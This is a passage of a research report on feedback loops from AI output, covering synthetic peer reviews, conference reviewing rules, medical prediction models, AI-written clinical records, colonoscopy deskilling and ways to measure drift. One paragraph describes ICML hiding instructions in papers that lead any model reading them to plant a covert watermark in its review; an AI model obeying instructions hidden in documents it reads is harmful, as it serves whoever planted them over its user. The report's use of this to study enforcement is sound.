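Entropy measures how evenly a model uses the rating scale. If *p* is the share of reviews with a given rating, entropy is the sum of −*p* × log₂(*p*) over all the ratings. A model that always gave the same rating would have an entropy of 0, and one that used four ratings equally often would have an entropy of 2. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally used ratings. This number was about 5.0 for the model trained only on official reviews, 4.5 for the one trained only on synthetic reviews, and 5.2 for the official reviews themselves, which had an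 entropy of 2.38.

Low ratings were affected most. When an official reviewer rated a paper 3, the model trained on official reviews rated it 5 or 6 in 54.7% of cases, and the model trained on synthetic reviews did so in 68.5%. The second model was therefore more lenient towards weak papers, as well as less varied.

All of the narrowing in ratings and most of the loss of spread across papers had occurred by the time a third of the training reviews were synthetic. The distance between reviews of the same paper fell steadily as the synthetic share increased. Ratings were slightly less narrow when the model was trained entirely on synthetic reviews, but this difference may not be meaningful, because the reported margins of error come from generating the reviews three times, not from retraining each model. The early drop is still a reason to doubt that a modest share of AI reviews is harmless.

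Ho and colleagues describe the change in the last row as making reviews of the same paper about 11% more similar. The 11% is the fall in the distance between the reviews. Similarity, which is 1 minus the distance, rose from 0.841 to 0.858, or about 2%. Both figures are correct, but the larger one makes the reviews sound more alike than they are.

Part of the narrowing may come from the researchers' sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours likely outputs. If a model considered only two ratings and gave them probabilities of 60% and 40%, this temperature would change them to roughly 66% and 34%. Every successor wrote its test reviews at this temperature, but those trained on synthetic reviews had also learned from text that it had already narrowed. This fits Taori and Hashimoto's finding that models which favour the most likely answer amplify the patterns in their data. Ho and colleagues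 did not vary the temperature, so they did not test this explanation.

#### A second round of training

The researchers then trained another generation from two of the successors, the one trained without synthetic reviews and the one trained with 33%. Each of these models generated the synthetic reviews for its own successors.

When the new round used only official reviews, it removed most of the earlier difference between the two family lines, which ended up about equally varied. When the new round included synthetic reviews, the line with earlier exposure became more uniform. The distance between its reviews of the same paper was 3.0%, 5.1% and 7.9% lower than in the other line when 33%, 66% and 100% of the new reviews were synthetic.

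Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure makes a model more susceptible to narrowing. But the exposed model also produced narrower reviews, and training its successor on them could cause the same result with no change in susceptibility. Researchers could separate these explanations by training both model lines on the same synthetic reviews.

#### Partial repair by steering

Retraining on official reviews is expensive, so the researchers also tried to repair a narrowed model while it was running. For 500 papers, they compared the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for its own review with that for an official review of the same paper. They averaged the change from the model's reviews to the official ones, then added a quarter of that average to the model's last layer as it wrote.

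This steering closed about 13% of the gap in rating entropy between the model trained entirely on synthetic reviews and the one trained on official reviews, and about a fifth of the gap in spread across papers. The steered model's rating matched that of at least one official reviewer on 73.4% of papers, up from 72.5%, compared with 74.6% for the model trained on official reviews. However, reviews of the same paper became even more alike, with the distance between them falling from 0.142 to 0.132. Steering also needs official reviews as a target, so it can't restore a standard that those reviews no longer meet.

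#### From the experiment to real reviews

The experiment covers one small model, one field and two rounds. Ho and colleagues point out that more varied reviews are not necessarily better, and that their measures may reflect style as much as substance. The baseline is also not free of AI influence, since Liang and colleagues had already found AI-modified text in reviews for ICLR 2024. No person read the synthetic reviews before they became training data, so the experiment follows a loop from model to model and omits the effect of AI output on human reviewers.

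The same researchers also built TrustReviewer, a practical reviewing model, from official ICLR reviews dating from 2018 to 2025. That period includes the feedback trial, in which reviewers revised more than 5,000 reviews after receiving suggestions from Claude. Unless filtering removed them all, TrustReviewer's training data includes some of those revised reviews. This would be a documented real-world path from one model's output, through human reviewers, to another model. It doesn't show that the revised reviews made TrustReviewer worse, and they may have improved it.

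### Conference rules

Conferences have different rules on how reviewers may use language models, and papers describe the same rule differently. ICLR's policy for 2026 required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for the result. Abdulhai and colleagues describe ICLR as forbidding AI-generated reviews, Saha and colleagues say it allowed only polishing, and Baumann and colleagues list it among conferences that permit models for writing reviews. According to Emi's summary, reviewers could use a model for spelling and grammar, but having it write the entire review was a potential breach of the code of ethics.

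ICML split its 2026 reviewers between two policies because the people it surveyed were about evenly divided, according to its *Intro LLM Policy*. Only 74 of the 500 past reviewers it contacted for the second survey replied. Policy A banned language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but ICML's *LLM Policy* forbade asking a model for strengths and weaknesses, key points or an outline. Authors could insist on Policy A if they also followed it as reviewers.

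ICML enforced the ban by hiding instructions in the submitted papers for any model reading them to put a covert watermark in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to 506 reviewers who had broken the rules they had agreed to. Baumann and colleagues report that about 1% of all reviews were flagged, whereas 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted using a model under the ban. The survey's respondents may not be typical, and the watermark would also miss reviewers who pasted only their own drafts into a chatbot.

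Newer rules require more evidence of how a review was written. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires reviewers to write an initial self-report without AI and asks those who polish it with a model to share everything they typed into that model. A substantial mismatch between the self-report and the final review counts as misrepresentation, and the conference may then reject all of the reviewer's own papers. QIP, a conference on quantum information, allows AI as an aid, but its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* requires reviewers to check any AI analysis they rely on and to describe their use of AI on the review form.

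Such records would help establish provenance, but a developer can use them to select training data only if they are published with the reviews. ICLR says authors will not see the self-reports, which are for the chairs who oversee reviewing.

### Reviewers who write without AI

As of October 2026, no study appears to have tested whether using AI for peer review or reading AI reviews changes the standards reviewers apply when they write unaided. For example, a researcher may use a model to help her review for several conferences, receive AI reviews of her own papers and read those submitted by her fellow reviewers. If she then writes a review alone and says less about clarity than she once did, that would be carry-over. Abdulhai and colleagues found different criteria in AI-generated text, but this doesn't show that people have adopted those criteria.

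Comparing human reviews from 2021 with those from 2026 would not show whether AI has changed how people review. Pangram's detector classed about 75% of the AI-polished reviews in the harder part of Saha and colleagues' test as human, so a recent sample of reviews classed as human would contain many that a model had edited. People who still write reviews without AI may also differ from those who use it, and the papers under review have changed.

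Conference organisers can study how people review without AI more easily than outsiders can, because they know who wrote each review. ICML could compare the later unaided reviews of people it randomly assigned to the two policies in 2026, although widespread rule-breaking would make any difference harder to detect. ICLR could use its self-reports to identify unaided reviews by people who otherwise use AI, as long as they had not read a model's summary of the paper first.

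## Medicine

Doctors often find out whether a judgement was right, whereas the complaints office has no independent check. A laboratory can show whether a polyp was precancerous, and doctors can see whether a patient deteriorates as a model predicted. But patient outcomes are not independent of the model when doctors act on its predictions, because treatment changes what happens to the patient. AI systems also write text that stays in medical records, and doctors who work with AI may perform differently when it is off.

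### Correct warnings that look wrong

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff who see a warning give fluids and a steroid, which may prevent the drop.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents 40 of the 60 cases. The record then shows 20 correct warnings and 80 apparent false alarms. It doesn't distinguish the 40 patients who would have been fine anyway from the 40 who were fine because the warning led to treatment. An evaluator who compared predictions with outcomes would conclude that 20% of the warnings were correct, when the true figure is 60%, and the more effective the treatment,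 the larger this error would be.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 similar patients deteriorate without a warning, but only 20 do when a model warns staff. If a developer retrains the model on the outcomes of patients who had warnings, it will estimate their risk at 20%. If it gives warnings only above 50%, staff will get none for the next 100 such patients, and 60 will deteriorate unless staff notice the danger themselves. Retraining on those cases would bring the warnings back. Perdomo and colleagues described the same kind of alternation in theory, but here each round without warnings would leave 40 patients to deteriorate whom a warning could have protected.

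The record can also make a harmful prediction look right. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that guides the use of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. The model estimates that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves the machine for patients with a chance of at least 10%, so these patients don't receive it and die. After retraining on their deaths, the model predicts a survival rate of 0%. Even if ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would have no data to show it.

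This is harder to detect than the lender's missing data on refused applicants, because the hospital has outcome data for every patient, and each death seems to confirm the prediction.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its predictions appear to improve. A model's accuracy after its introduction is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps.

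An illustrative example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital gives it only to the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

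The following figures are invented to illustrate how the hospital could miss this harm. Suppose it used to give everyone radiotherapy, and that 70 of every 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 of every 100 with fast-growing ones were alive after six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group, but without it only 30 of every 100 patients in the second group live that long. By withholding radiotherapy from the second group, the new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths per 100 of these patients within six months.

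The usual test of such a model is its AUC, the probability that it predicts a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. With equal numbers of slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because more of the patients the model predicted would die have died.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC is good news for patients:

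| Policy before the model | Patients treated under the new policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Those expected to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Those expected to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. If staff previously gave nobody early treatment, the sepsis warning belongs in the last row, so a falling AUC would be a sign of success.

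The table assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no characteristic, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals would meet all three conditions, so most couldn't use the table directly as a test. But it shows that a hospital that monitors only accuracy can end up keeping a harmful model or withdrawing a useful one.

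The researchers similarly conclude that, in their set-up, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for deciding treatment, because it cannot have changed anyone's outcome. The sepsis model's prediction of 60% was right until staff acted on it, which made it wrong.

### Separating risk from the effect of treatment

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest testing prediction models as researchers test treatments, by randomly choosing which wards or hospitals use them. Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients are on wards where staff see the warnings and 50 are on wards where they don't. If staff on the second group of wards give no early treatment, 10 patients deteriorate in the first group and 30 in the second. The hospital learns that the underlying risk was 60% and that the warnings prevented two thirds of the cases in the first group. However, such trials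 are expensive and can be unethical, and they are slow enough that a model may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

Another option is prediction under intervention, in which a model estimates a patient's risk separately for each possible treatment decision. In the sepsis example, it would estimate a risk of 60% without early treatment and 20% with it. Estimating the first figure from ordinary records requires data on similar patients who went untreated, and there are none if staff treat everyone the model flags. If staff leave untreated only the flagged patients who look well, the untreated group will be healthier, and the treatment will seem less effective than it is. Statistical methods can adjust for differences that the hospital recorded, but not for unrecorded ones, such as a nurse's impression of a patient.

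*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this would leave less data to learn from. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend a simpler step, measuring how often staff follow the model's advice. If staff nearly always follow it, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign that the model is working.

Keeping old data may help too. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of feedback loops in healthcare in which retraining on the full historical record was more robust than updating a model with recent data alone. The sepsis example may show why. If the hospital has records of 300 similar patients from before the warnings, 180 of whom deteriorated, adding the 100 treated patients gives an overall deterioration rate of 50%, compared with 20% for the recent patients alone. Old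 data only delay the problem, though, because the overall rate falls to 40% once 300 treated patients have joined the record.

Support for this mechanism comes mostly from theory, numerical experiments and hypothetical patients. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described feedback loops of this general kind as "not yet observed in healthcare". *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites two papers by Adam and colleagues, one on feedback loops between models and future data (2020) and one on errors that grow when developers update deployed models (2022). As of October 2026, nobody appears to have shown that a clinical model in routine use got worse because its developer retrained it on outcomes it had influenced. Reporting standards may be part of the reason. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI,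 a guideline for publishing prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect performance.

### AI text in medical records

Hospitals also use generative AI to draft reports, discharge summaries and notes. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had introduced it into clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon.

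One example is a patient with a small pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that is hard to see on an X-ray. An AI-assisted report lists "no acute findings" and stays in the patient's file. If a developer later trains a model on that file, the model learns to classify similar images as normal.

To test where this could lead, He and colleagues trained a model on real medical text and had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained a second model only on that dataset, a third only on the second model's output, and so on, for four rounds after the first. Each new model started from the same pre-trained version, so training one model repeatedly could not have caused the decline.

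The largest test used GPT-2 and 216,307 chest X-ray reports that radiologists had written between 2011 and 2016. The number of different words in the generated reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. By the last round, the sample contained no masses, nodules or fractures, though common conditions such as pneumonia still appeared. Some of the missing findings are especially important to report, since a nodule can be an early cancer.

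A newer and larger model, Qwen3-8B, failed differently. When the researchers trained it in the same way on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. Many of the new words were irrelevant, and terms for distinguishing types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A hospital that monitored only vocabulary size would have thought the model was improving.

#### Reports that wrongly reassure

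He and colleagues also tested a system that writes reports from X-ray images. Every version learned from the same 9,781 real X-rays, paired with synthetic reports. After four rounds, fewer than 1% of the system's reports were unique. The rate of false reassurance, where a report listed no acute findings although the patient had a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Using real images did not prevent this because the synthetic reports no longer described them.

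The direction of this result is clearer than its size, because some of the paper's figures conflict. In one place, the system's ability to detect a pneumothorax falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the system reports a pneumothorax in 95.2% of all images by the last round, but also classes 95.2% of them as normal. The share classed as normal at the start is 60% in one passage and 40.1% in another. A counting tool that treated phrases like "no pneumothorax" as positive findings could explain the pneumothorax figures, but this explanation isn't in the paper.

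The same procedure amplified a bias in a model that generates X-ray images. Men made up 53% of the patients in the real images and about 70% in the last round of synthetic ones.

#### Mixing in real reports

In a smaller version of the GPT-2 test, with 5,000 reports per round, the researchers replaced some of the synthetic reports with real ones. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower figure means better predictions. The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text.

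| Training data in each later round | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

He and colleagues conclude that 50% to 75% real data may be necessary, though most of the improvement in predicting real reports came from the first 25%. But with 25% real data, the model's own reports used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 they used with none. Choosing which real and synthetic reports to keep, instead of mixing them at random, raised this to 93, which is still very few. A model can therefore remain fairly good at predicting real reports while writing very repetitive ones.

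Adding more synthetic reports did not help, but it may not have hurt either, because the result for synthetic data alone varied widely (211.5 ± 209).

Training on synthetic text alone is an extreme case. It would happen in a hospital only if a model wrote every new report, doctors filed them all unread, and the developer discarded everything written earlier. Gerstgrasser et al. found that models deteriorated much less when developers kept the old data. He et al. acknowledge that their set-up was accelerated and that contamination in real hospitals may be more gradual.

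### How much doctors change

The experiment also left doctors' corrections out of the training data, although He and colleagues measured how much correction the text needed. Two physicians edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, until they considered them clinically acceptable.

| Model that wrote the summary | Content needing revision | AI text kept |
|---|---|---|
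| Trained on real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| One synthetic round later | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| Two or three synthetic rounds later | 87.6% on average | Under 22% |

Even the first model's summaries needed a lot of correction. If hospitals filed the corrected versions, the next model would be trained on text that a physician had largely rewritten, and the decline would probably be much slower.

He and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that human review fails in practice because fluent text gets past doctors who are busy or reading casually. That is plausible, but their test doesn't show it, because the two physicians were assigned to correct the summaries and rewrote most of the bad ones. To test the claim, researchers would have to put errors into drafts during an ordinary shift and count how many reach the patient's file.

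AI can also draft a doctor's replies to patients and her notes of visits. As with the caseworkers' letters, she might leave a draft unchanged because it is correct or because she hasn't read it, and a heavily edited draft might still contain the AI's advice.

The evidence from He and colleagues comes entirely from experiments, mostly on models trained on real patients' records. It shows that text models can deteriorate when trained on unedited model output, but not that any system in clinical use has deteriorated this way.

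### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence from routine care concerns doctors' own skills in colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

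Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After its introduction, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI from about three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

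| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

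If the drop is real, it also affects how to read randomised trials of these systems, because some of the apparent benefit of AI could come from doctors doing worse with it off. In the second period, detection was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, both below the original 28.4%.

#### Other explanations for the drop

The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. This freed capacity, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel,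 which would have helped to test whether they were rushed.

The detection rate with the AI on also fits poorly with the idea that doctors lost skill. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same system raised detection by about a fifth. With similar patients and equally careful doctors, it should have raised the starting rate of 28.4% to about 34%. The actual rate was 25.3%, which is closer to the roughly 27% expected if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find (a fifth more than 22.4%). However, doctors could also have become less careful whether the AI was on or off, so this evidence is not conclusive.

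The largest drops came at the two centres with the highest initial rates. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the study's result but interpret it differently. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on other parts, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the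 study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

#### Later studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

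| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had access to it. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level after the AI was no longer available.

The Norwegian study found no significant effect, though judging by its confidence intervals, it was probably large enough to detect one as big as the Polish study's. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, while the interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors ran from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%. However, the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian one left out the smallest polyps, which may be the easiest to overlook. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss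 of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI entirely. If so, it would be a weaker form of carry-over than a lasting change in skill.

A Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. AI and non-AI examinations therefore took place over the same period, as in Poland, but detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that some of the 53 doctors already had high detection rates and continued to improve without AI, while the others showed no significant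 change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors' skills can change for many reasons over such a long time.

Reviews from 2026 reflect this disagreement. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the findings inconsistent. The Polish result is a reason for hospitals introducing AI to measure how well doctors perform without it, but current evidence does not justify assuming that AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas.

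A lasting decline could affect later AI systems as well as patients. A detector trained on recordings labelled with only the adenomas that doctors found would learn to treat the missed ones as normal tissue. None of the three studies examined a later system trained on its data, so they provide no evidence that a deployed detector has deteriorated in this way.

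## How to measure drift and limit it

The Polish colonoscopy study could not fully separate a change in the doctors from a change in their patients, because each period had different patients. Drift is easier to measure when the cases are documents, because an organisation can ask people to judge the same unchanged document again at intervals. If their answers about this document, called an anchor item, change over time, the difference can't be due to a change in the document.

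### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used anchor items with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated the overall quality of seven research ideas from 0 to 10, then rated a second set of seven, typically about three weeks later. An AI system had generated six of the ideas in each set. The seventh, the anchor, came from a recent paper in the researcher's field and was the same in both sets. Nobody had told the researchers that it would return.

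Ratings of the unchanged idea rose by an average of 0.44 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may have been due to chance. The study would have needed about 200 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size.

The evidence that individuals are inconsistent is much stronger. Test-retest reliability, a measure of how closely a person's second rating matches her first, was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change. A manager who re-rates one old case two points more strictly has therefore learned very little about her standards. Averages over many people are more informative because individual inconsistencies partly cancel out.

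Between the rounds, the team tuned an AI evaluator to match the researchers' first ratings and used it to pick the AI ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but ratings of the unchanged idea had risen by more than that. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the unchanged idea, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower than the old one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

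Their conclusion that tuning a system to one set of ratings produces only transient gains seems too strong. The interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible. Also, on average, nearly half of the AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which left the tuned evaluator little room to improve the selection. A safer conclusion is that higher ratings don't show a system has improved unless someone has checked how ratings of an unchanged item moved over the same period.

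The study also doesn't show that AI caused any change in the researchers' judgement. All of them saw AI-generated ideas in both rounds, so there was no comparison group without AI. They may have become more familiar with the rating form. Zhang and colleagues tested several other explanations, including the order of the ideas and the time between rounds, and none accounted for the changes.

### A test with a comparison group

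An organisation can add the missing comparison group. Suppose the housing company randomly assigns one team of caseworkers to use the drafting tool for six months and another to work without it. Both teams judge the same set of old complaints before and after the six months, without seeing any drafts. The table shows the share of complaints for which each team would approve a goodwill payment.

| Team | Before | After six months | Change |
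|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Without the tool | 50% | 53% | +3 points |

The estimated effect of the tool is 8 − 3 = 5 points. The other three points presumably have another cause, such as a new manager at head office or a court ruling in favour of tenants. Without the second team, which provides the comparison that Liapis and Panagopoulos call for, the company would have attributed all eight points to the tool.

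Five points may still be chance. Suppose each of the four percentages comes from 200 independent judgements. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is then about 3.5 points for each percentage. The estimated effect combines all four, so its standard error is larger:

√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +19 points, so the company can't tell whether the tool made caseworkers more generous or less. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 1,600 judgements for each percentage. Even then, a true effect of five points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,100 judgements for each percentage.

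These figures assume independent judgements, which a real test wouldn't have. Twenty caseworkers who each judge 80 complaints produce 1,600 judgements, but a strict caseworker is likely to be strict in all 80 of hers. Having the same people judge the same complaints twice partly solves this, because a caseworker's usual strictness cancels out when the company compares her earlier and later answers. If the correlation between those answers is 0.6, a team that judges 640 complaints twice gives the same precision as a team that makes 1,600 separate judgements before and another 1,600 after.

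Caseworkers' judgements may shift by different amounts. If these individual shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimated difference between two teams of ten will have a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many complaints each person judges. The company needs more caseworkers to reduce that error.

Assigning whole teams has another weakness. If one team gets a new leader during the test, her influence will look like an effect of the tool. Assigning individuals avoids this, but colleagues who sit together share phrases and opinions, so people without the tool could pick up its standards from those who use it. The comparison would then underestimate the tool's effect. Assigning many teams in separate offices would be best, though few companies have enough such teams.

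The anchor complaints have to stay out of the training data and the assistant's document store. The company should also change names and other identifying details, because caseworkers may remember a striking case and repeat their earlier answer.

The company can also test each new version of the drafting tool on the same complaints to see whether the payment rate in the drafts has changed since the last version. This is cheap, and earlier tests won't affect the results as long as the complaints have never entered the model's training data.

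### Judging first, and judging without AI

Most of the support for the remedies that organisations could try first comes from reasoning about how the loop works and from experiments designed for other purposes. For example, a company could require a caseworker to enter her own decision before she sees the AI's draft. This prevents her from anchoring on the draft's figure, and the company can train its next model on her first answer instead of the final letter.

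Judging a complaint before seeing the AI's draft protects a caseworker's current decision better than it protects her later judgement. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before they saw the network's answer, yet their first answers still moved towards its bias over the session. Judging first also takes time. If it added two minutes to each of 30 complaints a day, the caseworker would lose an hour, and she might soon start entering any figure just to make the draft appear. The company could check for first answers entered within a few seconds, but it couldn't easily tell a careless answer from a quick, confident one.

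The office could also withhold the draft altogether for a random sample of complaints. This prevents both deference and anchoring in those cases, and the resulting letters are a more reliable comparison than letters from days when the tool was down or from cases too delicate for it. If the drafting tool raises output by 15%, as the support agents' assistant did, withholding it from one complaint in 20 would add less than 1% to the office's workload.

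However, a small sample can reveal only large changes. If the office handles 10,000 complaints a year and decides one in 20 without AI, it gets 500 decisions, enough to estimate the payment rate to within about four percentage points. That is barely enough to notice the fall from 40% to 36% in the first section's example.

The caseworkers in the sample will have read drafts for the rest of the week, so carry-over can affect these decisions too. A permanent group that never uses the tool would be less exposed, but it would have to be large enough to handle a useful number of cases, and its members might resent doing more work per letter than their colleagues. In medicine, withholding a useful system can also harm patients.

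### Recording what people saw

An exposure log records, with each decision, which draft the caseworker saw, which version of the model wrote it, when she opened it and what she changed. A developer can use the log to train on answers given before seeing a draft, and to leave out unedited drafts or give them less weight, though logging does not itself reduce anyone's exposure to AI. The log also shows how much of the AI's output people accept, one of the numbers needed to estimate whether a feedback loop will stabilise.

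A log won't capture exposure to AI output through a chatbot on someone's phone, a phrase from a colleague or a standard that entered the office template last year. It also records how fast employees work, so caseworkers who think managers will use it against them may leave drafts open longer without reading them more carefully. Even with an accurate log, a developer who keeps only the letters with no recorded exposure may end up with an unrepresentative sample, made up mostly of delicate cases.

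Organisations can also use such records to discount derived reports, so that three notes based on one summary count as one piece of evidence. Huang and colleagues did this by adding constraints to the ordinary training of their two small models. A model's answer had to stay the same when a report only repeated an earlier one, and change by the right amount when a report contained a new observation. It also could not depend on the order of the reports.

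The clearest test compared reports with the same author and result that the prompt described either as copies or as new observations. After ordinary training, the two models showed only about 3% and 7% of the correct difference between the two cases. With the new method, they showed 78% and 77%. The new method also reduced errors by 41% and 44% in how far the models changed their answers when new evidence followed either repeated reports or another new observation.

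The new method used 13 versions of each training example, compared with seven in ordinary training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra versions. The new method's individual predictions were also slightly worse when the starting probabilities and source records were unlike those in training.

### Random exploration and reweighting

A log doesn't help with cases that nobody looked at. If the tool closes some complaints on its own, the company could still send a random sample of them to a caseworker and give each sampled case more weight to represent those that weren't sampled.

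For example, the tool closes 2,000 complaints in a year, and caseworkers review a random 200. They find 30 that were wrongly closed because the tenant should have had a payment. Each reviewed case had a one in ten chance of selection, so it stands for ten, and the estimate is 300 wrongly closed complaints in total. The margin of error puts the true number between about 200 and 400. Large weights correct the sample but also magnify the effect of chance. If caseworkers had reviewed only 20 complaints and found three errors, each case would stand for 100. The estimate would still be 300, but the range would be roughly 60 to 760.

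Exploration works best when it means giving someone more attention than the tool recommended. A lender can afford a few risky loans, but a hospital can't withhold an effective treatment from patients at random just to improve its data. If the reviewers have drifted, exploration still gives the company a representative sample, but the judgements in it are influenced by the tool.

### Checks from outside the loop

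Checking against outside outcomes can show whether a change was an improvement, and in the small model of repeated retraining it could make the bias shrink toward zero. A radiology department can check against laboratory results, and a support centre can check whether the customer's problem was solved.

A goodwill payment has no equivalent. The closest substitute would be for the housing company to have outsiders, such as experienced complaints reviewers from another organisation, decide a random sample of cases from the original evidence, without seeing the draft or the final letter. If a file takes an hour on average, having two people review each of 100 files would take 200 hours of work, so few companies would do this often.

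Appeals are a cheaper check, but they cover only the tenants who pursue them. The decision can also change the outcome, as when staff treated the sepsis patients whom a model had flagged. Reviewers from outside the company may use the same language model as the caseworkers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the decisions were right.

### Varied models and older data

Using more than one model might prevent everyone's judgement from moving in the same direction. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest that varied prompts, culturally diverse models and adversarial checking could weaken the tendency towards uniform decisions. They also cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on algorithmic monoculture, the risk that decision-makers who all rely on one algorithm end up worse off collectively even though it makes each of them more accurate.

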